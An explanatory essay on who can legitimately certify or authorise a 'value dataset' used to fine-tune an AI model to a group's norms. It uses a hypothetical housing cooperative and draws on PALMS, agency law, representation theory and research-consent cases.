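# Who certifies a value dataset when small groups fine-tune models on their own norms

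## What is a value dataset, and what would it mean to certify one?

A value dataset is training data meant to make an AI model follow the norms of a particular group or institution. A congregation might build one to pass on its teaching about marriage, a hospital to apply its visiting policy, and an online forum to discourage posts its regulars dislike. The people who assemble the data will usually want to present it as the group's own. Anyone affected by the model must either trust that claim or find a way to check it.

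A hypothetical housing cooperative with 600 members wants an assistant, a chat program that answers questions about the house rules and drafts first replies to complaints. Sixty of the members belong to a minority with different customs. After a death, their relatives come to stay for a week or more, and visitors fill the flat late into the evening. A drafting committee of five, less than 1% of the membership, will produce 1,000 training examples. Even if the committee were chosen by lot, it would include none of the sixty about 59% of the time.

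### Fine-tuning, and why a cooperative can afford it

A language model generates text using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on vast amounts of general writing. Training a model from scratch can easily cost millions, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. Fine-tuning takes an already trained model, called the base model, and trains it further on a much smaller dataset. Each example shifts the parameters a little, so the model's answers come to resemble the examples while it keeps most of its general knowledge.

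Adjusting every parameter of a large model still takes a lot of hardware. The usual way round this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. If W is one of the model's tables of numbers, LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two thin tables that multiply out to the size of W, and γ is a fixed scaling constant. A table of 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers. With B and A each eight numbers wide, the add-on for that table holds 64,000. Experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that the add-on learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and falls behind only when the data outgrow its capacity. Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning, so it has an interest in the answer, but a thousand short examples sit well inside the range it tested.

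The computing bill is trivial. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists training prices from about $0.40 per million tokens (word fragments) for the cheapest model to $32 for the most expensive. If the cooperative's 1,000 examples average 500 tokens and training goes through them three times, the total is 1.5 million tokens, which would cost between $0.60 and $48. The main burden is the labour of writing the examples, which would take the committee about 167 hours at ten minutes each.

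Not every developer offers fine-tuning as a service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. A small group starting today will more likely use an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published.

If a group has a short list of clear rules, putting them in the model's instructions may well be enough. But *VASTU* (2026), a study of how well language models recognise what online communities value, found that small fine-tuned models substantially outperformed every prompted model it tested. It attributes this to how much of what a community values is implicit and has to be learned from examples. The study measured recognition of valued comments, which is quite different from giving someone sound advice.

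A group may not need its own model. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public input into AI, helped several communities write rules for chatbots and reported in *Community Models* that members made little use of the results. They could already get what they wanted by asking an ordinary chatbot. CIP concluded that shared rules matter most where a system applies to everyone and individuals cannot get around it. The cooperative's assistant is such a system, since a member who dislikes its interpretation of the guest rule cannot opt out of the rule.

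### Three forms of value dataset

The most direct form of value dataset is a set of example answers for the model to imitate. Suppose a member asks whether her brother may stay for three weeks. The committee writes the reply it wants the model to give: guests may stay fourteen nights, and for longer stays she should tell the house office, which normally agrees if the neighbours do not object. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, then the company's language model, on such demonstrations, written by people they had hired to show how the model should behave.

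Preference data record which of two or more answers a person judged better. Suppose a member complains about music after ten at night. One draft reply threatens the neighbour with a formal warning, while the other suggests a conversation first and offers a mediator. A committee member picks the second. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how training turns many such choices into a reward for the model to maximise. The record includes the choice but not the reason, which may have been a house policy or just a liking for the politer letter.

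In this field, a constitution is a written list of principles that a model is trained or prompted to follow. The cooperative's might include "Treat a death in the family as a reason to relax the guest and noise rules." A model can then generate training examples. It drafts an answer to a made-up question, compares the draft with the principle, and rewrites it for the dataset. In a later stage, a model applying the constitution replaces human judges in deciding which answers earn a reward. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) see the method's main advantage as giving people a document they can read, cite and argue with, whereas preference data leave the values unstated.

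That advantage also makes the result harder to check. One sentence about mourning can yield hundreds of examples that no member has read. Each example depends on the base model's interpretation of what counts as family and how far "relax" goes, so members' approval of the sentence does not extend to the examples.

### An early case: PALMS

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) showed how little data it takes to change a model's behavior. At OpenAI, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 on a "values-targeted dataset" of 80 questions with answers of 40 to 340 words. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) puts the dataset's size at about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth the size of GPT-3's original 570-gigabyte training data. Seventy of the questions covered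 broad subjects, such as why San Francisco does not build more housing, and only ten addressed topics on which the model had done badly, including the question "What makes a person beautiful?"

The two researchers wrote the target positions themselves, one for each of eight sensitive categories from abuse to terrorism. They also wrote the questions and, for the ten sensitive ones, an outline of the answer. A professional writer whom they hired turned this into finished text. (In a first attempt one of the researchers had written the answers, and the model's output came out as weak as the samples.)

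They then fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 of many sizes and put 40 test questions to each. Three raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the researchers' positions. Scores rose in all eight categories, with the largest gains in the largest models. The gains varied by category, with the average going from 3.04 to 4.23 on relationships but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. The models also produced less toxic language. A control model trained on ordinary passages from books and Wikipedia improved less on toxicity, so good prose alone does not explain the change. On most tests of general ability, the largest model stayed within one percent of its earlier accuracy.

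Thirty-four of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set, so the model had applied the positions to new subjects. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that it was drawing on similar text from its original training, and they warned that the method might therefore work less well for cultures that appear little in that text. For the cooperative, this means that a few examples may be enough to teach the model the majority's idea of a considerate neighbour but far too few to teach it the mourning customs of the sixty.

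The researchers acknowledged that the positions came from "one cultural lens", the American one they felt able to model, and that it was shaped by US law and industry priorities and so by powerful institutions. They thought it unclear who should determine a model's behaviour, but held that members of a community must inform any stance that affects them. OpenAI listed whom to consult and who is accountable among the open questions. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a critical study of GPT-3's values, welcomed the human involvement but called the process costly, and urged attention to the values of everyone involved, the engineers and writers as well as the raters. The raters scored agreement with positions that had already been written, so their high marks show that the model had picked up the researchers' view but don't show how many people share it.

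### What certification means

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for testing and inspection published by two international standards bodies, defines certification as a third party's statement that an object meets the requirements. A first party provides the object or is the object, and may be its designer, owner or promoter, for example. A second party, such as a buyer or a consumer group, has an interest in using the object. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the object. The vocabulary calls a first party's statement a declaration (in everyday terms, a self-declaration) and has no separate name for a second party's statement.

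"Data" and "claim" are both listed among the things that can be assessed this way, so the vocabulary allows a certificate for a value dataset, but it excludes some likely issuers. If the committee of five vouches for its own 1,000 examples, that is a self-declaration, even if the committee hires a consultant and controls the work. A neighbouring cooperative that hopes to reuse the dataset is a second party. The sixty would be hard to classify if they reviewed the examples that touch on their customs, because members of a cooperative own the thing they use. Their review would not be certification, though it could be worth more than an outsider's, since they know what a mourning visit involves.

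Under this definition, certification also needs a written requirement. "This dataset carries our values" is too vague to test. Existing proposals for certifying datasets avoid this problem by using other kinds of requirements. *SIEVE* (2025), which covers code datasets, focuses on whether a dataset is complete, clean and legally compliant. The cooperative's file could meet all three conditions even if no member had agreed to its contents.

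### Four claims that a certificate might make

A certificate of a group's authority could rest on a claim about origin, mandate (the power a group has given someone to act or speak for it on a stated matter), representativeness or fidelity. A reader who sees only the seal may assume all four. In each case below, one claim is true and the other three are false.

| Claim | What the certifier would assert | A case where only this claim holds |
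|---|---|---|
| Origin | The examples came from the people and sources on record | The committee's chair writes all 1,000 alone and records this truthfully. Nobody authorised it, the answers follow the chair's own tastes, and they contradict the house rules. |
| Mandate | The group empowered the makers to do this in its name | A general meeting properly appoints the five. They buy a commercial landlord's examples and pass them off as their own; these fit neither the members' views nor their rules. |
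| Representativeness | The examples reflect the norms of the whole membership, the sixty included | A former member, acting unasked and under the committee's name, captures how neighbours really treat one another. The rules that the meeting adopted are much stricter. |
| Fidelity | The examples say what the group decided | A contractor whom nobody appointed turns the adopted rules into examples without a slip and signs them as the committee. A valid but nearly empty meeting had passed those rules, and most members reject them. |

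The same distinctions apply to real datasets, though less neatly. *LKValues* (2026), a dataset of Sri Lankan societal values, used OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to turn 46,717 news items into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with a value and an explanation attached, and then used Google Translate to translate the English text into Sinhala. These steps document the dataset's origin well, but they don't show that Sri Lankans authorized it to represent their values. Whether news coverage is a fair guide to what Sri Lankans value is a separate question.

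Answers can depart from the norms they were written to express even when three people do all the work. One of the PALMS questions is "My spouse hit me. How do I cover the scar?" Under the researchers' outline, the writer was supposed to refer any request for medical advice to a licensed professional. The finished answer gives the number of a domestic violence hotline and never mentions a doctor. It is arguably the better answer, and it fits the researchers' separate position on abuse, but it does not follow the outline. The outlines were not part of the training data, so someone who inspected only the 80 questions and answers could not have noticed the difference.

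Representativeness is the claim whose failure a single score can most easily hide. Suppose 30 of the cooperative's 1,000 examples deal with mourning visits, and all 30 get the custom wrong. If the other 970 are correct, the dataset would score 97 percent overall while failing the cooperative's sixty members on the subject where they most needed it to be right.

Unlike the other properties, mandate can't be checked from the examples themselves. An auditor can compare the examples with the adopted rules, or ask members whether they agree with them, but reading the examples won't show whether the cooperative authorized the five to speak for it. That depends on what the members did, or failed to do, before anyone wrote the first example.

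## Who has the authority to speak for a group's values?

If a member asks what right the cooperative's five drafters had to write 1,000 examples in everyone's name, the drafters might cite an office they hold, a vote that appointed them, house custom, or their own expertise. If they have none of these, they can only give their word. Each answer needs different evidence and can fail for different reasons.

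### Five grounds for the claim

An office gives whoever holds it standing to decide certain matters. The evidence is a document that creates the office, another that appoints the holder, and a match between the office's remit and the dataset's subject. The match is easy to overlook. A Catholic bishop teaches with authority in his own diocese but not in the next one. A mufti gives opinions on Islamic law that another mufti may contradict. Many hospital ethics boards only advise, so a board's approval of answers about end-of-life care may show only that the board read them, not that the hospital adopted them. The office may also belong to the state, as with JAKIM, the Malaysian government's department for Islamic affairs, in which case believers may have had little say in who holds it.

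The evidence for a vote is the notice of the meeting, the text of the motion, the list of eligible voters, and the count. A motion "to develop an AI assistant" does not authorize anyone to decide which relatives count as family after a death. A very small share of members can also carry a valid vote. If the cooperative's quorum is 60 members, a motion can pass with 31 votes, about 5% of the membership.

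Custom has authority because members follow a practice and expect one another to follow it. The cooperative's complaint files and its older residents could both provide evidence of a custom. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares training data to legal precedent, since in both cases past decisions guide new ones. But several rules can fit the same precedents, and someone must choose between them. If the house office has let three bereaved families keep guests for ten nights, the rule might be "ten nights after a death" or "no limit until a neighbour objects". The files also cover only what reached the office, so if the sixty have held their mourning visits for years without a complaint, the files may contain no trace of the custom.

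Experts can show qualifications and a record of good judgement in their subject. A housing lawyer can tell the committee whether a fourteen-night limit on guests is enforceable. But the lawyer has no more standing than anyone else in the building to say whether the members ought to want such a limit, because that is not a legal question.

The remaining option is to rely on the developer's word. Solaiman and Dennison relied on little more in PALMS, where they wrote the target positions themselves and said so. A signed statement like this has some value because critics then know whom to ask. But if a member replies that these are not the group's values, the developer has no further evidence to offer.

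### What an upvote ratifies

Many online communities have no offices or general meetings, but their members vote constantly. On Reddit, a discussion site, users vote comments up or down, and the best-liked rise to the top. Those comments can look like advice that the community has approved. For *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) paired each of 11,565 posts from the forum r/relationship_advice with its highest-voted substantial comment, and had four inexpensive language models answer the same posts.

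The models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often as the commenters did, but they were much less willing to tell anyone to leave. The gap was widest where the forum was most united. On 153 posts, at least 70% of the qualifying comments used the language of leaving. There the top comments scored 0.87 on a measure of leaving versus staying, while the models scored between 0.34 and 0.57. (The "authorization" in the title is the permission to act that an adviser gives to the person asking. It has nothing to do with who authorized the adviser.)

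A dataset of top comments would therefore capture something real about the forum that these models lacked, but it would be a poor guide to what the members think as a group. Voting on the forum, as van Nuenen describes it, rewards bluntness and certainty and hides ambivalence. Strong agreement was also more common on familiar stories. Controlling behaviour made up 28% of the high-consensus posts but only 8% of all posts, while family conflict and cultural differences appeared in high-consensus posts at less than half their usual rate. A dataset built from the forum's firmest verdicts would have little to offer a family whose mourning customs annoy the neighbours. And people who upvoted a comment were showing that they liked it, not authorizing its author to train a model for them.

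### Authorization, accountability and resemblance

Political theorists have argued for decades about what makes one person the representative of another. Much of that argument starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarizes. Authorization is how a representative gains the position, such as through an election. Accountability is the ability of the people represented to punish the representative afterwards, or at least get a response. Resemblance, which Pitkin calls descriptive representation, is whether the representative looks like the people represented, shares their interests or has had similar experiences.

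The cooperative's committee could pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. If a general meeting elected the five members and specified their task in the motion, they have authorization. They may still have done the work badly, because on Pitkin's account authorization sets no standard for a representative's conduct.

Accountability depends on whether members can make the committee explain an example and have it removed once the assistant is in use. If the assistant tells a grieving family to send their guests home, and someone traces the answer to example 412, the members need someone to ask about it. They will have nobody if the five committee members disbanded after delivering the file. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability as giving an account from accountability as punishment, a useful distinction here because volunteers have little to lose. Mansbridge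 holds that where representatives already share the aims of the people they serve, it makes more sense to choose them carefully and have them give reasons than to police them. The committee could give its reasons by writing a sentence of explanation beside each contentious example, but the sixty members have reason to doubt that it shares their aims, as Mansbridge's approach requires.

A committee of five cannot represent the sixty in proportion, because they are a tenth of the membership and must hold either no seats or at least a fifth of them. If one of the sixty has a seat, that person will not resemble all the other fifty-nine in age, sex or devoutness. Choosing the committee by lot might make it resemble the membership more closely over many draws, but members cannot vote out someone chosen by lot. Pitkin noticed the same tension between resemblance and accountability.

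### Actual and apparent authority

The same question arises in law when someone signs a contract on another's behalf. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which summarizes US agency law, calls the person who acts the agent and the person they act for the principal. An agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the agent to act that way. An agent has apparent authority if a third party reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did.

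Suppose a housing cooperative's general meeting asks a committee of five to write training examples about guests, noise and repairs. The committee has actual authority over those subjects, but exceeds it by adding fifty examples on who may inherit a flat. The cooperative's newsletter announces that "our values committee" has written the assistant's training data, and a neighbouring cooperative reads this and copies the whole dataset. The committee has only apparent authority over the inheritance examples, because the newsletter presented it as speaking for the cooperative.

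The newsletter matters because it came from the cooperative. Under *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent. The committee therefore cannot create its own authority by putting the cooperative's logo on the file or calling itself the members' voice in the documentation. To confirm a mandate, a certifier needs evidence from the group, not from whoever made the dataset.

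Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can dismiss an agent by telling them, but outsiders may continue to rely on the agent as long as they reasonably believe the agent still has authority. If the meeting dissolves the committee but the old newsletter stays online, the neighbours may keep taking updates from people who no longer have authority to speak for the group. A mandate should therefore be dated and, ideally, have an expiry date. It should also cover contractors, because an agent needs authority to appoint a subagent.

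The analogy to agency law has limits. Apparent authority protects outsiders who relied on appearances, and it can bind a principal to a bargain it never wanted. That may be a fair way to decide who bears a loss, but it is not evidence of what the members value, so a certificate of mandate should require actual authority. Agency law also presupposes a principal that can grant authority. The cooperative has articles and a general meeting, but a loose online forum may have no body that can appoint anyone.

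### The founding problem

If the cooperative's articles say nothing about AI, someone must decide who can vote before a meeting can appoint a committee. The vote could be limited to the 600 members or include the lodgers and grown-up children whom the assistant's answers will also affect. A vote could settle this question only if someone had already decided who could take part.

Nations meet the same difficulty when they write constitutions. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, points out that constituent assemblies rarely create themselves. An existing authority convenes them, and some mechanism selects the delegates. The assemblies often ignore the limits placed on them at both stages, and Elster later observed in *Design Processes* that such bodies believe themselves omnipotent once they exist. In 1787, the Continental Congress told the convention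 in Philadelphia to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution, sent it to state conventions rather than state legislatures, and declared that nine states would be enough to ratify it, where the old rules had required all thirteen. They reasoned that an assembly was needed only because the old regime had failed, so the assembly should not have to obey that regime.

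He calls this constitutional bootstrapping. *Constitutional Boot-strapping in Chile?*, by Alemparte and Braver, applies the term to Chile's 2021 Constitutional Convention, which approved its own voting rules by simple majority although the law that created it required two-thirds. The convention said that its power came from the people. Alemparte and Braver doubt that the breach was justified, since left-wing parties already held more than two-thirds of the seats and could have passed their constitution lawfully.

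Beltoft and colleagues apply the problem to constitutions for AI models. They note that the authority needed to legitimate a founding process cannot exist before the founding, and they ask designers to be honest about who is doing the designing and by what mandate. That advice may be enough for the cooperative. Its members accepted the articles and the general meeting when they joined, so the designers can trace their mandate to an institution the members already recognize, even if the lodgers have a grievance. A forum whose moderators appointed themselves has no such institution.

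### Whether a later vote repairs it

One remedy is to hold a vote once the dataset exists. Agency law calls this kind of approval after the fact ratification. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that a principal who approves an unauthorized act is bound as if the agent had held actual authority all along. However, the principal must know all the material facts, and the approval must be specific about what it covers.

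DeMott illustrates the point with a Colorado case. A lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers, and the other side's insurer then argued that by doing so he had ratified the settlement. The court found that he had not clearly ratified it, because nothing he had signed indicated that taking the fund's money would have that effect. The law sometimes infers consent when a principal knowingly keeps the benefit of an agent's act, but members who have used the assistant for a year without learning what is in its training data have not approved that data.

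Reading all 1,000 examples would take each member about 25 hours, since at 500 tokens each they come to roughly 375,000 words. Few would do it, so an informed vote would depend on a good summary. The summary would have to identify the examples that stretch a house rule and those that deal with mourning visits, and list who objected to them. A motion to "approve the dataset" without such a summary would fall well short of the standard in the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, which is a conscious decision made with full knowledge.

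Whether members can approve a dataset retroactively also depends on whom its maker was acting for. According to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*, a court refused to treat several companies as having ratified an unlawful marketing text because the firm that sent it was not acting as their agent. If a stranger assembled a dataset from the house's message board for their own purposes, the meeting could adopt it from now on but could not retroactively make the stranger its representative.

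So ratification can make up for a missing mandate if the members know what they are voting on, but it can't fix a badly drawn electorate. If the lodgers can vote neither on appointing the committee nor on approving its work, the second vote has the same fault as the first. Ratification also does little for the sixty, since the other 540 could approve the mourning examples by nine to one even if all sixty voted against them. And people who choose their own ratifiers, as the framers did in Philadelphia, can choose ones who are likely to approve. Elster recommends that a specially convened assembly write a constitution and that ordinary legislatures have no central place in ratifying it, because institutions tend to give themselves a large role. On Elster's reasoning, the cooperative's board should neither write nor approve the examples, because it decides the complaints that the assistant will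 explain.

### Consultation and control

A group can take part in making a dataset without deciding anything. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) arranges forms of public involvement on eight rungs by how much power people have. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. Informing, consultation and placation come next. Arnstein calls these tokenism because people may hear and be heard but cannot ensure that anyone acts on what they say. Only the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, let people share in or take over the decision.

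The sixty could be on any of several of these rungs. If the committee sends them a questionnaire, that is consultation. If it gives them one of its five seats, where the other members can outvote them, that is placation. It would be a partnership if no mourning example could enter the dataset unless both the committee and a panel of the sixty agreed. If the panel alone decides, the committee has delegated its power. The sixty might make the same comments in every case, and the finished examples might even be identical, so a certifier has to find out who could have blocked an example to tell the cases apart.

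Arnstein thought that participation without a transfer of power is worse than useless to the powerless, because those in charge can say they considered every side while only some sides benefit. Beltoft and colleagues say only that designers should state which rung of her ladder of participation they are on, and do not claim that any rung is the right one. In their own proposal, public input mostly counts as tokenism, and a committee has the authority to decide.

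Beltoft and colleagues ran a computer simulation in which 1,000 citizens, some of them malicious, share a 50-seat committee with the model's developers. When at least three-quarters of the citizens were malicious, a committee with 75% developer seats still kept out almost every harmful provision, while nearly everything adopted by a committee with 25% developer seats was harmful. But the simulation assumes that developers never act in bad faith, which makes a result in their favour almost inevitable. A cooperative whose members distrust its board would have to reverse that assumption. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that reserving so many seats for developers reduces the citizens' real power.

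### The dispute over consulting religious leaders

In 2026 the largest AI companies were holding their own consultations. ABC News reported in *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026) that Anthropic said in May it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, though it did not list the traditions. Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon have also sought out religious leaders. A year earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view.

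Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to the idea of religion behind companies' efforts to extract moral principles from every faith and train a model on them. Scholars have argued for decades that a religion's rules are inseparable from the messy, improvised ways people live it. The picture of religion as a rule book comes from traditions built on scripture, mostly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. A company that trains a model this way will therefore favour some traditions and distort others, particularly those whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics.

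One argument for consulting religious groups is that the lab would otherwise settle questions of values itself. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the Vatican in May that a lab can't answer these questions and that religious traditions have considered them for millennia. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, attended a meeting the company held with Christians of several denominations and was impressed by how seriously it took the discussion. Staff explained the models in plain terms, and the guests then gave their views on subjects from the soul to chatbots for eight-year-olds.

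Keane is right about extraction, but his argument applies only to one use of the meetings, and there is still reason to hold them. A priest can explain why a proposed answer would offend a grieving parishioner without supplying a rule. Examples may also convey more of a group's lived practice than a list of principles can, though someone still has to decide whose practice to write down. But the meetings cannot give the company a mandate. As ABC News describes them, the guests advise and the company decides, which is consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Nobody could honestly certify that the resulting model speaks for Catholics just because some Catholics attended.

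The weighted average can also be a view that no one holds, which is easy to see in a small group. In a building where 540 members think three nights of guests is reasonable after a death and 60 think ten, the average is 3.7 nights.

### Public constitutions and recognized institutions

A model might behave well while people still question its makers' right to set the rules. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) distinguishes alignment, which is whether a system pursues the right objectives safely, from legitimacy, which is whether the people who live under it believe that those who set its objectives had the right to do so. Abiri thinks private companies can improve their procedures without gaining legitimacy. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, may make those decisions fairer, but it does not explain why Meta should make rules for public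 speech.

Abiri proposes a public constitution, a set of rules for a model that a political community adopts in public, publishes with reasons and can amend. He says this should happen in an institution that people already accept as speaking for them. The rules should be in a form they know how to read, and anyone who disagrees with a decision should get an impartial review. Abiri has states and large platforms in mind, but the scheme also fits a housing cooperative fairly well. The general meeting adopts the principles, the office prints them alongside the house rules, and a member who gets a bad answer from the model can take it to a panel with the power to correct the training example behind it.

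Because legitimacy in this sense consists of belief, however, people can be led to that belief. Abiri cites survey research from China in which legal formalities alone made policies, even the censorship of online speech, seem more legitimate to respondents, though the effect was smaller than that of fair and respectful treatment. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", and an official-looking seal on a value dataset might work the same way. Members may accept a certified dataset partly because of the certificate.

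### Minorities within minorities

Some members may have reason to fear even an institution that most people recognize. Suppose the cooperative, wanting to treat the sixty fairly, asks them to name two elders to approve the mourning examples. The elders explain that a widow receives visitors at home for seven evenings. Before, a young widow who wanted to stop after two could have settled this quietly with her relatives. Now the assistant tells anyone who asks that seven evenings is her community's custom and that the house respects it.

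Leslie Green argued in "Internal Minorities and Their Rights" (1994) that minority groups contain minorities of their own, who need protection from the group just as the group needs protection from the wider society. Susan Okin, in "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" (1997), argued that group rights often strengthen the men who already hold power, especially over home and family life, where outsiders seldom look. She wanted younger women in particular to take part in any negotiation over group rights, since older women may have a stake in the existing order. Ayelet Shachar's *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) describes the paradox that a state can leave some members of a minority more vulnerable by accommodating the group to make it more equal. One of her cases is Julia Martinez, whose tribe, the Santa Clara Pueblo, admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children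 of women who did. In 1978 the US Supreme Court left the membership rule to the tribe.

The opposing view is based on self-government. In "Are There Any Cultural Rights?" (1992), Chandran Kukathas argued that a community's authority rests on its members' willingness to keep living under it, and that their essential protection is the freedom to leave. On this view, outsiders who overrule a group's leaders on behalf of its dissenters impose their own norms. The argument is strong for a congregation that trains a model on its teaching about marriage. The congregation should not need approval from people who reject that teaching, and those people can worship elsewhere.

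But leaving is much harder in some groups than in others. Green doubted that staying in a religion or culture is a free choice just because members could tear themselves away. Okin later added that the women with the most reason to leave often have the least schooling and money to do so. Someone can leave an online forum in a minute, while a member who leaves the cooperative gives up a home. Even if the widow gave up her home, she could still face the same relatives.

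Shachar proposes dividing authority by subject, so that neither the group nor the state controls everything that matters to a person. The cooperative could divide authority the same way within its dataset. The elders would approve the examples that explain to neighbours what a mourning visit involves and why the stairs may be busy. Each household would decide how long to receive visitors, and the dataset would include no examples instructing a bereaved person on what her custom requires.

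Beltoft and colleagues propose a different protection. Where a disagreement persists, their constitution would print the minority's wording beside the majority's with equal standing, and the same body would draft both so that the minority's version is written as well as the majority's. To keep such entries rare, they require that the disagreement belong to a constituency, not just to individuals. The sixty would probably qualify, but a widow who dissents from them on her own would not. A limit on what the elders may decide would help her more than a record of the dispute.

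## Whose consent is needed, and what does it cover?

Suppose the cooperative's general meeting has properly appointed five drafters and authorised them to write in the members' name. In the complaint files, they find a letter that a widow wrote after a neighbour objected to her visitors. It explains the mourning evenings better than anything else on file, and the drafters would like to turn it into a training example, but nobody has asked the widow. Even if she agrees, her consent may not be enough, because the letter also describes the custom of the other fifty-nine.

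Individual consent means that each person who contributes material agrees to its use. Collective consent means that the group agrees through its own procedure, such as a vote or a decision by its elders. A project can have one without the other. For *Terms of Care* (2026), Choksi, Huda and colleagues interviewed the project leads of three disability organizations building image datasets. At the organization for people with dwarfism, the board decides by majority vote whether outsiders may survey the members and whether to join a major outside project. Such a vote commits the organization, but it doesn't show that any particular member wants her photograph in a dataset.

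An outside contractor bypassed a Kenyan organization for people with visual impairments and contacted participants and families directly in a matter involving children's data. This confused the parents and undercut the organization's safeguards. Even if every parent had signed a form, the contractor would have had only individual consent. The organization has since made training in rights and data law compulsory for all its members.

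The third organization usually asks members in large WhatsApp groups for consent to share their details, and everyone in the group can see who has agreed. Choksi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of trust and openness. They may be right, but it is hard to refuse in front of the leaders and other members, so a certifier should give these answers less weight than private ones.

### The Havasupai blood samples

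The standard example of individual consent failing a group comes from genetics. Sterling (2011), in *Genetic Research among the Havasupai*, recounts that in 1989 members of this Arizona tribe of about 650 people approached John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University whom they trusted, to learn why diabetes was increasing among them. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. By Sterling's account, Martin doubted the tribe would be interested, but Markow went ahead.

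About 100 members of the tribe signed a form that allowed research into "behavioral/medical disorders". Most had not finished high school, and for many English was a second language. All believed they were giving blood only for diabetes research. The researchers did not find the genetic link they were looking for, then studied other disorders without asking for consent again. Other researchers at the university used the samples for papers on inbreeding, alcoholism and the tribe's migration from Asia. The account of migration contradicted the tribe's beliefs about its origins.

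The tribe responded with a "banishment order" that kept university employees off its reservation, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010). In April 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members $700,000, return the samples, provide scholarships, and help seek federal money for a clinic.

Sterling blames the unclear form and the failure to go back to the community for new consent. Those failures explain the problem with the schizophrenia research, but the migration paper raises another. A claim about where the tribe came from concerns all 650 members, and roughly 550 of them had signed nothing. Even if the 100 donors had understood and approved every study, the rest would have had no say in research about their own ancestry. The settlement did not resolve this. *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) adds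 that the settlement also left open what counts as adequate consent when researchers store samples for later, possibly unrelated, studies.

Like a donor, the widow can agree to the use of her own letter, but not to a training example that presents something to the whole building as her community's custom. Giving the sixty a veto over everything their members say about themselves would be a mistake, though, because the young widow who wants fewer visitors would then need her elders' permission to say so. A workable rule is to ask the individual about personal material, and to ask the group as well when an example contains a claim made in its name.

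### The acts that consent might cover

If the widow lets the committee "use" her letter, she could be agreeing to as many as five different acts, which differ in how much she can take back later.

| Act | What happens to the letter | What she can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | The committee copies it into a folder of source material. | All of it, if the committee deletes every copy. |
| Training | The committee rewrites it as an example and fine-tunes the assistant on it. | The example, but not its effect on the model already trained. |
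| Publishing the data | The 1,000 examples go online and strangers download them. | The committee can take down its own page, but the downloaded copies remain. |
| Releasing the model | Anyone can download the assistant and run it. | Later versions can leave the letter out. Earlier copies keep working. |
| Letting others adapt the model | A commercial landlord trains it further on stricter guest rules. | Nothing, unless the landlord cooperates or has signed something. |

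People's comfort with AI training on their recordings can depend on who trains the model. Fifteen British community choirs recorded songs to train a singing AI model for *The Call*, a 2024 exhibition by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst at the Serpentine gallery in London. Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2024) surveyed the singers in *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*. Only 4% were uncomfortable with the artists training a model on their recordings, but more than 25% were uncomfortable with people outside the project doing so.

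Ding and colleagues conclude that a blanket yes or no misses what people care about. They also think the difference shows that transparency can reduce distrust, but their survey supports this less well, because it varied who would use the data, not how much the singers knew about it. The artists had travelled to record each choir, so the singers may simply have trusted people they had met.

The project also had singers vote on statements about who might use the dataset and the model, and for what. Ninety percent agreed to share the dataset with users who comply with its licence, and around 80% were interested in non-commercial sharing that credits the choirs and keeps the same terms. But the vote is weak support for a decision on everyone's behalf, because only 37 of the hundreds of singers voted, and two of the three opinion groups among those voters opposed public sharing and commercial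 use.

The organizers then combined the two kinds of consent. A Serpentine company acts as a trusted data intermediary, a body that holds the data and deals with outside users on the singers' behalf. Singers sign an agreement with it on permitted uses, security, credit and payment, and their collective preferences shaped the terms. The cooperative could do something similar by passing a motion that allows data collection and training now but requires another vote before anyone outside receives the data or the model.

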